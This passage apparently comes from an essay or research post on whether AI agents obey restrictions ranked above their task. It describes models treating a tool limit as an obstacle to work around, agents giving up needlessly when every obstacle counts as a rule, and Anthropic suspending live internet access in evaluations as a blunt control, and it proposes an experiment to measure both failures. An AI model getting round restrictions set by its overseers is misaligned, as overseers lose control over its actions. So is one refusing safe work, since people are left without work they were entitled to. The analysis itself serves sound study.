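They also don't show that ranked objectives fail. That would require evidence that Anthropic had trained these models to rank restrictions above the task, and that the models broke the ranking anyway. A model may also treat a restriction, such as a limit on one of its tools, as a fault to get around rather than a rule, in which case even a perfect ranking would make no difference. The box-pushing robot had the same problem when its state didn't distinguish the rug from bare floor.

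The effect of Microsoft's rule also depends on what counts as a rule. If every obstacle counts, an agent will give up when a page fails to load. If only explicit prohibitions count, it can use any workaround that nobody thought to prohibit. A useful experiment would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the rules rank above the task, then give both some tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule and others with obstacles that they may safely get around. The first set would measure how often each version stops when it should, and the second how often it gives up unnecessarily.

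Anthropic immediately responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like closing off the whole rug, this works even if the agent considers only its task, but it also rules out every evaluation that needs the live internet.
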